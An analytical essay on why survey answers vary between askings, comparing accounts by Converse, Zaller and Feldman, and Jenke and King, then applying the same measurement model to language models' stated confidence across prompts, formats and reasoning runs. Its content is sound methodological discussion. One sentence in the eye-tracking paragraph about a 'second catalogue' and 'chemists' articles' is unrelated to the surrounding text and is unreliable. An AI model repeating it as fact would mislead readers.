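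Each fifth has only about 107 people, so the figure of 0.52 for the lowest could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.65. Something that affects a whole interview, such as the respondent's mood that day, could also create a temporary leaning. Still, the table suggests that noise in single answers is widespread, as Achen thought, and that uninformed people's underlying views are less lasting, as Converse would expect.

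The American panel from 1976 points the same way. People who placed the candidates correctly on none of the four issues had scale scores that correlated at 0.68 between interviews, compared with 0.36 for such people in the 1972–76 panel, where the gap between interviews was much longer. The two surveys asked different questions, but people who answer at random should be as inconsistent after a few months as after four years. In the British panel, by contrast, the correlations for the uninformed were low and did not fall further with time: 0.25 after three years, 0.21 after four and 0.23 after five. Perhaps uninformed people's opinions last for months, but only a small part of them lasts for years.

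### Other explanations for the gap

One objection to the comparison is that correlations depend on how much people's attitudes vary. Freeder and colleagues found that people who know the parties' positions have more extreme scale scores than people who don't. If both groups had the same amount of error, correlations of 0.82 for the informed group and 0.34 for the uninformed group would require the informed group's true attitudes to have about nine times the variance. That is a large difference, but unequal variance could well explain part of the gap.

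To check, Freeder and colleagues measured how far each person's answers moved between waves, which doesn't depend on how much people differ from one another. On a seven-point scale, the average person's score moved by 0.76 points. Their estimates imply that someone who placed the parties correctly on four issues moved about 0.32 points less than someone who placed them correctly on none. Informed people therefore give steadier answers, but the difference is less dramatic than the contrast between 0.82 and 0.34. On single items, uninformed people's answers were more spread out than informed people's but still correlated less over time.

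The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Someone who cares about abortion will both hold a steady view and find out where the parties stand, so knowledge may be a result of having an opinion. Someone else may learn the party's position and adopt it. Freeder and colleagues are neutral between these accounts, because they need only show that stability differs between people. But the direction affects what a stable answer means. They mention that some people may give their party's position because it is the first thing that comes to mind when an interviewer asks. Such people would give the same answer every time, so a panel survey would record a very stable attitude even if they had not thought about the policy at all.

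Another possibility is that the people who know least about the parties have lasting views on each issue but no general leaning. If an answer is split into leaning, specific view and momentary variation, adding items to a scale doesn't change the over-time correlation for a group without a leaning, because averaging cancels the specific views as quickly as the noise. Freeder and colleagues found that adding items barely raised the correlation for people who placed the parties correctly on none of the issues, and they concluded that these people's true stability was only about 0.36. But a scale made of different issues can't separate unstable opinions from stable opinions that don't share a general leaning. Uninformed people's lower correlations on single items show that their answers are noisier or less lasting, but not which.

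A vague question may be harder for people who know less, and this seems the hardest reply to answer. A well-informed person who hears that government should "help" with health insurance can guess which proposal the interviewer has in mind. Someone else may think of one proposal in the first interview and another in the second, while holding a firm view on both. In that case the noise comes from the question and the respondent together, and a difference between groups doesn't show that the less informed have no opinion. The within-person comparison doesn't exclude this, since people may find questions clearer on the issues they know. Turney's experiment is a small example with a question of fact, where the usual format made less educated people appear to know less than they did. A similar experiment on opinions would give people with equal knowledge either a vague or a concrete version of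 the same question in both waves. If the concrete version made the less informed much more consistent, vagueness would explain much of their instability.

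## Randomness in how people choose an answer

Comparing informed and uninformed people shows whose answers are noisier, but not why someone with a view would give two different answers to the same question. Zaller and Feldman objected in 1992 that calling this "measurement error" doesn't explain it either.

Their own explanation is that people answer by averaging whichever considerations (reasons for favouring one side of an issue) are in mind at that moment. Chance and recent events determine which considerations those are. In a study they ran in 1987, a teacher strongly favoured more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools.

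After some of the policy questions in that study, interviewers asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered. People whose remarks in both interviews all favoured one side gave the same answer both times in 87 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the question. For people whose remarks were evenly balanced, the figure was 50 to 59 per cent, though there were only 7 to 11 of them per question. This is weaker support than it looks, because people tend to mention reasons for the answer they have just given, so anyone who switched sides probably mentioned reasons for both. Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted who would switch.

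Suppose 80 per cent of the considerations in a woman's head favour the liberal side of an issue, and she answers from whichever comes to mind first. Over many interviews she will give the liberal answer 80 per cent of the time, and any two of her answers will differ 32 per cent of the time. If she averages three considerations, she will give the liberal answer about 90 per cent of the time, and two of her answers will differ only 19 per cent of the time.

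A panel model would assign this woman a stable true attitude, because her long-run average does not change. On Zaller and Feldman's account, however, she has a stable mixture of reasons, some of which favour the other side. They conclude that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance".

### The same question twice in one survey

A month between interviews leaves time for real changes of mind. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, a working paper dated May 2026, cut the gap to a few minutes. Their measure of instability is the share of respondents who give different answers when they meet an identical two-option question twice. For this share to mean what researchers want it to mean, three things have to be true:

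- nothing happens between the two askings that would give a person a reason to change;
- people don't remember the question or their earlier answer;
- people who drop out are neither more nor less changeable than those who stay.

In a panel survey these conditions conflict, because a gap long enough for people to forget their answers also gives them time to learn something new or leave the panel.

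Jenke and King therefore asked the same question twice in one survey, with several similar questions in between to distract people. Most of their questions describe two made-up candidates and make people choose one. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (King, 2026), a set of slides on the same research, shows an example with thirteen attributes. One candidate is a 52-year-old Hispanic Republican who favours letting undocumented immigrants stay, and the other is a 60-year-old Asian American Democrat who opposes it. Survey researchers call this a conjoint question, and they vary the attributes at random to find out which ones sway people.

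The design builds on *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi, King and colleagues, 2026). In its surveys, people who saw the same pair of candidates twice within moments chose the same one only about 75 per cent of the time. None of the 9,472 respondents mentioned the repetition. If some noticed it anyway, they would probably have repeated their earlier choice, so the real instability would be higher than the measured one.

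Jenke and King measured instability in 53 surveys over three years. On average, 23.0 per cent of respondents changed their answer, nearly half the 50 per cent expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

They compare this with one of the earliest panel studies, which asked voters in Elmira, New York, in 1948 how they would vote and asked them again a month later. They calculated bounds instead of a single figure because some voters dropped out, and concluded that between 11 and 33 per cent had changed their answer. The midpoint, 22 per cent, is almost the same as the modern average, so they infer that instability has stayed level for three quarters of a century. A midpoint is too weak a basis for that inference. If the bounds are of the usual worst-case kind, where the lower bound assumes that none of the missing people changed and the upper bound assumes that all of them did, about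 14 per cent of those who answered twice had changed. The figure of 22 per cent would then assume that half of the missing people had changed too.

In Converse's panel about 35 per cent of people switched sides over two years. That figure isn't directly comparable with the rate of switching within minutes on conjoint questions, because Clayton and colleagues found that answers to conjoint questions are notably noisier than answers to traditional ones. The two rates therefore don't show that about two thirds of the switching in Converse's panel would have happened within minutes.

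### What changed the rate and what didn't

Jenke and King tested whether poor questions caused the instability by improving four questions from the 2008 American National Election Study. They added missing labels to the answers, shortened two questions into one, and separated two issues that a single question had combined. They then randomly assigned people to the old or new wording. Instability rose slightly on two questions and fell slightly more on the other two, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The only wording that clearly raised instability was one they had deliberately made very confusing, which asked which candidate people did "not dislike the most".

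These tests can't show that the old questions are unbiased. Adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion may make many more people give an anti-abortion answer, but if the word is there both times, it pushes both answers the same way, and nobody's answer has to change between the two. A survey could therefore get stable answers and still be badly biased. Jenke and King make this point, and use it to explain why decades of better question design haven't made answers more stable.

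They tested Zaller and Feldman's account by trying to control which considerations came to mind. Some respondents saw the same extra question, or prime, before each of the two times they answered. One prime, for instance, suggested that voters should prefer candidates of a certain age. If answers change because different considerations come to mind, repeating the prime should make them more consistent. None of the five primes made more than a slight difference to consistency, although they did shift people's answers. However, each prime adds only one consideration, and when candidates have a dozen attributes, many other considerations can still vary.

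Time and attention mattered much more. When Jenke and King randomly limited how long people could spend on each question, instability was about 50 per cent with two seconds and 26 per cent with six. Among people with no limit, instability fell with time spent up to about ten seconds, then stayed at about 22 per cent. People who said they had been very preoccupied with worries about work, money or family before the survey were 13 percentage points more unstable than those who had not been preoccupied at all. So part of the randomness comes from lack of effort, but most of it remains when people take their time.

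The rate also depends on the question. On eleven standard survey questions, it ranged from almost zero for the respondent's gender to 53 per cent for a question about environmental regulation with a seven-point scale. Jenke and King attribute the differences to how much thought a question demands. Some of the gap comes from the number of options, though, because any move along the scale counts as a change, and people who picked at random among seven points would change 86 per cent of the time. Jenke and King also put the same questions to 1,500 simulated people generated with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to check for bots among their respondents. The simulated answers changed much less often than the human ones.

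In another experiment, Jenke and King tracked people's eyes as they read the candidates' attributes. The more a person's gaze differed between the two times they were asked, the more likely they were to change their answer. Jenke and King filmed one respondent and played the film to the tracker twice to find out how much of the difference came from the tracker. The two recordings differed by 258 on their measure of distance, compared with an average of 653 for 609 real people, so they attribute at least 60 per cent of the difference to the people. One film is weak evidence for a lower bound, but the method is good. The second catalogue served the same purpose for the chemists' articles.

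### Choosing by the odds

Jenke and King call the randomness that remains "intrinsic human stochasticity" and say its most direct source is how people make decisions. They define a preference as a fixed fact about which option is better for a person. People don't know this fact for certain, so each person has a belief, which is the probability they give to an option being better.

A woman who is 75 per cent sure that candidate A is better for her could choose A every time, as the standard theory of rational choice recommends, and her answer would never change. Or she could choose A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and experimenters have observed it in people and in animals including pigeons, fish and bees. Someone who is 70 per cent sure will be right 70 per cent of the time by always picking the likelier option, but only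 58 per cent of the time by matching (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

To find out whether people do this in surveys, Jenke and King ran eight experiments in which they told respondents the odds. In one, respondents learned only that there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country, and then chose between A and B for four offices. About 45 per cent split their choices between the two. Other versions made B the likelier candidate, changed the odds, checked that people had understood the instructions, or let them divide ten votes between the candidates. Across the eight experiments, 45 to 66 per cent of people split their choices, and the average was 50.5 per cent.

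If everyone had matched the odds in the version with four offices, about 68 per cent would have split their choices, because a matcher has about a 32 per cent chance of picking A all four times. The observed 45 per cent would result if about two thirds of people matched and the rest always chose the same candidate.

It is less certain that these choices were random. A cautious voter who doesn't know which candidate is better may deliberately give one office in four to B as insurance. Dividing ten votes seven to three is a single decision, which a person might make the same way every time. The experiments show that many people don't put everything on the more likely option. To show that the same person decides differently on different occasions, the researchers would have to give people the same odds twice and compare how they split their choices.

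### How a fixed preference gives a changing answer

Suppose that a person gives one of two answers with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. The chance of giving that answer and then the other one is p × (1 − p), and the chance of the reverse order is the same. Therefore:

chance that two answers differ = 2 × p × (1 − p)

The chance that a person's two answers differ is 50 per cent when p is 0.5, 37.5 per cent when p is 0.75, and about 23 per cent when p is 0.87. So if everyone had the same p, an instability of 23 per cent would mean that people give their usual answer 87 per cent of the time. In that case 13 per cent of answers are unusual, but about 23 per cent of pairs contain a change, because either answer in a pair may be the unusual one.

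Nothing about the person has to change for this to happen, but researchers disagree about what stays fixed. Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a true preference and sometimes reports the opposite, which they call swapping error. The three accounts below lead to the same observed answers:

| Account | What p = 0.87 means | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping error (Clayton and colleagues) | The person prefers one option and reports the other 13 per cent of the time | The preference |
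| Probability matching (Jenke and King) | The person is 87 per cent sure which option is better and chooses it that often | The preference and the belief |
| Considerations (Zaller and Feldman), one per answer | 87 per cent of what might come to mind favours one option | The mixture of reasons |

Jenke and King accept that they can't tell from the answers alone whether people have lasting preferences or form judgements when asked, for example by averaging considerations. Their explanation therefore conflicts less with the true-attitude model than their title suggests, because that model treats random choice as part of the error. Their contribution is to argue that much of the error comes from the person and would remain even if the question were perfect.

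### Where the evidence is weak

An average switching rate of 23 per cent could mean that everyone is slightly unpredictable. It could equally come from a mixture like Converse's, in which 54 per cent of people never change their answer and 46 per cent toss a coin. Telling these apart would take asking each person four times. If everyone had a 0.87 chance of giving their more likely answer, 8 per cent of people would split their answers two and two, compared with 17 per cent in the mixture. The differences by preoccupation and time spent suggest that people vary a good deal in how predictable they are, but not that they fall into two groups.

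The existence of a preference is partly an assumption. Clayton and colleagues build it into their model, and Jenke and King define it before they collect any data. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* (King 2024), a summary of an earlier talk on the project, lists stable preferences that change "only with reason" among the conclusions. The direct experiments on odds can't support that conclusion, because respondents knew only the candidates' odds. Jenke and King's other evidence against non-attitudes is the large literature that finds meaningful patterns in survey answers, including studies by Achen, Erikson, and Ansolabehere and colleagues. That literature doesn't establish how many people on a given issue have a p near 0.5, as Converse's coin-tossers do.

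Surveys make heavy use of conjoint questions, which ask people to choose between invented candidates. Nobody can have a stored opinion about these candidates, so everyone has to work out a choice on the spot. This makes the method good for studying how people weigh considerations but less good for finding out whether they hold settled views on abortion or taxes.

The short gap between repeated questions also makes some kinds of noise hard to detect. Someone who reads a vague question one way will probably read it the same way five minutes later, but perhaps not two years later. Considerations can persist too, since a teacher preoccupied with the state of schools is likely to remain so until the end of the interview. Zaller and Feldman found that the conflict that mattered arose between interviews and seldom within one. Repeating a question within a survey therefore measures only the fastest-changing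 part of the randomness, and vague wording and shifting considerations both remain possible causes of the slower part.

### What an average recovers

Averaging reduces random variation whatever its source, so the advice for survey researchers is the same on all these accounts. Researchers can ask more questions and, as Jenke and King recommend, repeat the most important one within the survey to see how much the answers vary. They will need to ask preoccupied people more questions to reach the same precision as with others.

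The meaning of the result depends on why answers vary. Suppose that a researcher could ask one woman the same question twenty times, without her remembering, and that she picked option A about 87 per cent of the time. If she matches probabilities, that average directly estimates her belief, and she is about 87 per cent sure that A is better. If she makes swapping errors, sometimes choosing the option she did not intend, she may have no doubt that A is better, and the other 13 per cent measures only how often she makes that mistake.

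She may also be much less sure than 87 per cent. Economists often assume that people choose whichever option seems better at the moment, after a small random disturbance to their judgement. Suppose she thinks A has a 60 per cent chance of being better, and the disturbance shifts this figure with a standard deviation of 9 points. She will choose A whenever the disturbed figure is above 50 per cent, which happens about 87 per cent of the time. Asking her more times would make the 87 per cent more precise but would not bring it closer to 60.

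## Treating a language model's confidence as a noisy measurement

A researcher can't ask a woman the same question twenty times without her remembering it, but with a language model this is easy. A new conversation contains nothing from the last one, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same between askings, and the model can't drop out of the study. Jenke and King needed these three conditions for a clean measure of instability and could only approximate them with people. On paper, then, the measurement model from the survey dispute suits a language model at least as well as a voter:

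log-odds of the reported probability = credence + random error

The credence in the equation is in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 73 per cent has about 1 and 95 per cent has about 3. Probabilities below 50 per cent have negative log-odds, so 5 per cent has about −3.

The equation uses log-odds because probabilities stop at 0 and 1. Someone who is 98 per cent sure can hardly err upwards, just as Achen's respondent with a true opinion of "strongly agree" can err only towards the middle. Log-odds have no end points, but certainty has infinite log-odds, so a researcher has to replace every report of 100 per cent with something lower. If four prompts give 50 per cent and a fifth gives 100, the average log-odds correspond to 86 per cent when the researcher replaces the 100 with 99.99, and to 71 per cent when the replacement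 is 99.

Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in a claim by asking it to state a probability or by using its token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a prompt asks whether the claim is true, the probability of the token "True" is a measure of the model's confidence.

However, token probabilities are assigned to words rather than meanings, which adds noise. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose case needs attention. Under one wording of the prompt, a model might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Under an equivalent wording, it might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The probability of each phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their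 combined probability is 0.60 both times.

### Propositions in place of people

Survey researchers compare the true attitudes of different people. With a language model there is usually one respondent, whose credences differ from one proposition to the next. So each proposition takes the place of a person, and each prompt takes the place of an item. Reliability becomes the share of the variance in log-odds across propositions that comes from differences in credence. A wave is one round of giving the model the prompts.

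People may change their minds between survey waves, so Heise and the Wileys needed three waves to separate real change from measurement error. If a model's parameters are fixed, its credence can change between rounds only when the researcher adds evidence to the prompt or switches to another version of the model. If the researcher does neither, stability is 1, and the correlation between answers to two equally good prompts estimates reliability.

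Applying this reasoning to a language model also avoids a problem with issue scales. The 23 economic questions in the American panel were about different policies, so their average mostly measured a general leaning. Averaging a model's answers to 23 wordings of one claim measures its view of that claim.

However, if a model had firm credences about some propositions and produced unrelated numbers for the rest, the averages from two long sets of prompts would still correlate strongly, as they did for the believers and coin-tossers. High reliability across many propositions therefore doesn't show that the model has a credence in each of them.

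### Asking the identical question again

Many researchers run models with deterministic decoding, where the software always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt produces the same text every time. Two runs then correlate perfectly, and a naive calculation gives a reliability of 1, as it would for a program that turned the number of letters in the prompt into a percentage.

To see what goes wrong, it helps to divide the error into two parts:

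log-odds = credence + effect of the wording + sampling variation

Deterministic decoding removes the sampling variation, but every run of a prompt repeats the same wording error. A survey respondent who remembers her first answer and gives it again likewise repeats its error. If the software instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, repeated runs differ, but averaging them reduces only the sampling variation. Suppose the wording contributes an error variance of 0.8 and sampling contributes 0.2. Averaging a hundred runs of one prompt leaves an error variance of 0.802, while averaging one run of each of a hundred differently worded prompts leaves 0.01.

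Dixon measured how much repeating a question can improve a language model's probability estimates. He gave GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.0-mini made-up scenarios in which he could calculate the correct probability of each of three possible states. He put each scenario to the models five times with deterministic settings and converted their token probabilities into estimates of the correct ones. On 100 test scenarios, variation between the five runs made up 1.79 per cent of the squared error for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.72 per cent for GPT-4.0-mini. Nearly all of the error was the same in every run, so more runs would hardly have reduced it.

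Reliability therefore has to be estimated from variation across prompts, and those prompts have to differ in the respects that might matter. If every wording puts the evidence in the same order, the effect of that order is common to all the answers, so the calculation attributes it to the credence.

### Easy and contested propositions

Reliability also depends on the propositions. Suppose the error has a variance of 1 on the log-odds scale for every prompt and proposition. A model with a credence of 50 per cent will then typically report something between 27 and 73 per cent.

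If a list runs from obvious truths to obvious falsehoods, its credences might have a variance of 9 on the log-odds scale, which puts propositions one standard deviation from the centre at 95 and 5 per cent. With an error variance of 1, reliability is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.90. A list of contested propositions might have a variance of only 0.25, with credences of 62 and 38 per cent one standard deviation from the centre. Reliability is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20, although the model and the prompts are the same.

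| Propositions | Variance of credences | One prompt | Four prompts | 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious truths to obvious falsehoods | 9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Contested | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Averaging 16 prompts cuts the error variance to 1/16 and raises reliability on the contested list to 0.80. It would take 36 prompts to reach 0.90, which a single prompt achieves on the easy list. By the same arithmetic, politicians looked more reliable than citizens only because their views were further apart.

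A reliability figure for "the model" therefore means little without a description of the propositions. A study that mixes "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Peru" will find very stable credences, but this is little evidence that the model's credence about whether a drug will pass its next trial is stable. The error variance is a better figure to use in other studies, though it may also differ between kinds of proposition.

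### One hidden number and sixteen prompts

The most direct test of this measurement model dates from September 2026. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one unobserved number for each case could predict how a model answers many different prompts about it. They used three tasks:

- In the medical task, the model reads a profile of a patient from an American health survey. The uncertain proposition is that the patient has chronic kidney disease.
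- In the game task, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The proposition is that a particular player is one.
- In the scientific task, it reads the materials of a social-science experiment. The proposition is that the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

Nine models each answered 16 prompts about each of the 500 cases in every task. The models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1, one offered five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one offered five ranges of probability. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

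Twelve of the 13 decisions came in three framings. One told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another told it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that won 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 if not. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes above 20 per cent in all three. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 5, 10 and 33.3 per cent.

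In their statistical model, each case has a hidden value z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's credence. The stated probability varies randomly around z. Decisions follow

log-odds of answering yes = α + β × log-odds of z

where α and β belong to the prompt and are the same for every case, and β is positive. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z equal −α/β, so these two numbers fix its threshold. β determines how strictly it keeps to that threshold. With a threshold of 20 per cent and a case where z is 0.4, a β of 1 gives a yes 73 per cent of the time and a β of 5 gives one 99 per cent of the time. Once z is known, the 16 answers are independent of one another, which is the survey model's assumption that errors on different items are unrelated.

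Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other constants from 64 per cent of the cases, used 16 per cent to decide when to stop fitting, and kept 20 per cent, about 100 cases per task, for testing. For each test case they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. In one test they predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability reports, and in another they predicted the reports from the decisions. The model could have failed these tests, because the answers it predicted played no part in estimating z, whereas Heise's model fits any three waves exactly, whether or not it is true.

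They scored the predictions with a concordance index, which is the proportion of pairs of cases with different actual answers that the prediction puts in the right order. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with a general index of capability.

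In two harder tests, Smolin and Wilder fitted the model on two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three tasks. The predictions remained highly accurate for the best language models but became considerably worse for the less capable ones. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement for any language model. The 16 answers about a case therefore seem to have little in common beyond the one hidden number, which may or may not be a belief.

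### How much one stated probability recovers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether asking for a probability gives nearly the same information as the hidden number z, which is meant to summarise 16 answers. They inferred z from the stated probability alone, used it to predict each answer, and compared these predictions with ones based on all the other answers. They then measured the share of the concordance above chance (0.50) that the stated probability recovered. For example, if predictions from the other answers had a concordance of 0.90 and those from the stated probability had 0.86, the share recovered would be 0.36 / 0.40, or 90 per cent.

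For the best models the share was over 90 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the hidden value, and the hidden value was less closely related to their decisions. So the models that most need extra prompts are also the ones whose answers have the least in common, which leaves less for those prompts to recover.

A strong model's stated probability falls short of the full set of answers by much less than one economic question fell short of the 23-item scale, although the figures measure different things.

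Two features of the design make the results look better. A concordance index, like a reliability coefficient, is higher when the cases differ more. A model that can tell a healthy 30-year-old from a diabetic 70-year-old will put many pairs in the right order, but we can't tell from the scores how well it would do on patients whose risks were all between 10 and 15 per cent. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which they could not extract a usable answer to every one of the 16 prompts. This removed no cases for GPT-5.6 Terra but 37 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The gap between strong and weak models may therefore be larger than the scores suggest.

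The fitted thresholds show a kind of inconsistency that isn't visible in the concordance scores. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action under an equivalent instruction, while the strongest models hardly showed such effects. This reluctance to bet shifts α for the betting prompts but leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so one hidden number can still predict the answers well. The error in the equation averages zero, so it can't explain a steady reluctance, which would remain even if the models were asked for more bets.

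### Different reasoning, different credence

Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before answering and sampled each word at random according to its probability, so the reasoning differed from run to run. To see how much this mattered, they took 30 cases per task, had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning about each, and asked for a probability five times after each piece. They did this with Gemma 3 12B and the larger DeepSeek V3.2, collecting 750 probabilities per task from each. Typically, about half the variance in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

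If the total variance for a case is 1 and half of it comes from the reasoning, the average of five probabilities that follow the same reasoning has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 0.6. When each probability follows its own reasoning, the error variance of the average is 0.2. Asking again in the same conversation is therefore much less useful than starting a new one.

It's less clear that the variation between pieces of reasoning is error. Smolin and Wilder put all 16 prompts to the model after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning, sometimes substantially. If the reasoning had disturbed only the final number, it would not have shifted the decisions to match. The reasoning seems to lead the model to a temporary view that affects what it does next, much as reading about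 a wasteful dam led the man to oppose foreign aid that day.

Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another better than chance. Each of the two models therefore has something like a stable credence for each case, though its answers in individual conversations vary around it. Averaging answers over many fresh conversations estimates this credence. A user who wants to predict what the model will do later in the current conversation needs to know the temporary view it holds there.

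### New wordings

Other studies changed the prompts less than Smolin and Wilder did, often by rewording a single instruction, and the confidence of strong models changed little. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet about 100 queries and requested a confidence score between 0 and 1 in two ways that differed by only a few words. The scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. In the random-error model, this would be a reliability of about 0.86. But two such similar requests probably share most of their errors, so 0.86 is better read as an upper limit.

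Even a little noise can matter to someone who acts on a cut-off. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) held fixed a set of answers from DeepSeek and Sonnet and asked again for the confidence in each, using equivalent prompts. Changing the prompt alone moved between 4.0 and 9.1 per cent of answers across a threshold of 0.8. Random error easily explains this, because an answer whose true credence is close to 0.8 will sometimes fall on one side of it and sometimes on the other.

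The same study measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. A paraphrase raised this from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek, while the two variants lowered it from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 for Sonnet. These results are consistent with the random-error model if some prompts are noisier than others, as some survey questions are. But which prompts are noisier may depend on the language model, so a researcher can't assume that the best wording for one will be best for another.

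Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, ran a much larger comparison. They tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, most with 7 to 123 billion parameters, using 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets. They used ten versions of the instructions, which differed in phrases such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". To score robustness, they took the standard deviation of each question's confidence scores across the versions, averaged it over the questions, and subtracted the result from 1.

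Confidence that the models stated in words scored 0.98 or 0.99 on all four sets, so it typically varied by only one or two percentage points across versions. Larger models generally stated their confidence more consistently, but size made no regular difference for several of the other methods.

These scores are less reassuring than they look because they measure steadiness only across versions that led to the same answer as the default one. On PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects, roughly 36 per cent of the versions led to a different answer and were excluded.

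A method that gives every question the same score would be perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues therefore checked whether confidence changed when a model gave an answer with a different meaning, and found that stated confidence hardly changed. A spread of two points between wordings is trivial if credences range from 10 to 90 per cent, but reliability is only one half if the true credences for different propositions also have a spread of two points.

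### New arguments in a new order

Dixon tested the effects of paraphrasing a prompt and reordering it separately. He presented 24 of his scenarios twice each in several forms and checked whether the estimated probabilities stayed within a margin he had fixed beforehand. When he paraphrased the prompt, the estimates stayed within the margin in 93.8 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 100 per cent for GPT-4.0-mini. When he put the evidence before the definitions of the possible states, the figures fell to 70.8 and 81.3 per cent, although the prompt contained the same information.

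In a smaller set of 12 scenarios per model, contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction in 95.8 and 100 per cent of runs. Their stability under paraphrase therefore didn't come from insensitivity to evidence.

Random error can explain the effect of a paraphrase, since small shifts in either direction would cancel over many wordings. Whether it can explain the effect of order depends on the direction of the shifts. If putting the evidence first raises the estimate in some scenarios and lowers it in others, a researcher can treat order as another source of noise and average over several orders. If putting the evidence first always favours the same state, the average depends on which orders the researcher included. The percentages record how often the estimates moved too far, but not in which direction.

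### New formats

Much larger inconsistencies appear when small models express confidence in different formats. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each version answered 500 questions from each of six sets covering facts, arithmetic and harder mathematics.

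In Format A, the model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. In Format B, it chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". In Format C, it could answer or pass, scoring 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. Answering therefore scores better than passing on average only if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Ghosh and colleagues had decided in advance that the rank correlations between formats should be at least 0.60.

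| Formats | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A (number) and B (label) | 0.126 |
| A (number) and C (answer or pass) | −0.069 |
| B (label) and C (answer or pass) | 0.247 |

Part of the explanation is that the reports varied little. In format A, 13,121 of the 15,000 reports were 90 or higher. When nearly every proposition gets the same number, reliability is bound to be low, as it was for the list of contested propositions.

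A single credence with independent errors still can't produce these three figures. Under that model, each correlation would be the product of the two formats' correlations with the credence, so the formula Heise applied to three waves would also work for three formats. It gives the numbers from 0 to 100 a reliability of 0.126 × (−0.069) / 0.247, or about −0.04, but a reliability can't be negative. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the 95 per cent interval for the negative correlation runs from −0.111 to −0.030. Pooling five models and six question sets may have distorted the figures somewhat. The random-error model comes closest to fitting if the numbers from 0 to 100 contain almost no information about a credence.

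The behaviour behind the correlations supports the same conclusion. When these models claimed at least 90 per cent confidence in format A, they still chose to pass in format C 26.8 per cent of the time. Some of this could be noise in the decision to pass. But random errors average to zero, so they would not push seven in eight reports to 90 or above whatever the question. Such a push towards high numbers is a response bias. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a similar excess in several small models, whose stated confidence, averaged over prompt variants, was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

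The models had better information than their stated confidence reflected. Ghosh and colleagues also had each model answer every question ten times and measured how well the answers agreed. On 842 test questions where they could compare the methods, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as the verbal labels did. So the poor correlation between formats does not prove that a small model lacks a credence, but it does show that asking for a percentage is a very bad way to find one.

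These results are compatible with those of Smolin and Wilder because the two groups studied models of very different ability. In strong models, one hidden number accounts for answers in quite different formats, while in the smallest models even the sign of the relation between two formats can be wrong. Neither result could have been inferred from the other, so a claim that language models have or lack stable credences needs to specify which models.

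### Averaging paraphrases in practice

Wording can change a model's answer as well as its confidence. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions and found that overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases. But on many questions the models switched between right and wrong answers, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23 per cent. Converse found the same pattern in the American panel, where the totals stayed steady while individuals changed their answers.

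Models often gave the right answer to at least one paraphrase, and the study takes this as a sign that they know the answer but retrieve it inconsistently. Achen might have agreed. But this is weak evidence unless the right answer is hard to guess. A respondent guessing at random among four options would answer at least one of five paraphrases correctly 76 per cent of the time.

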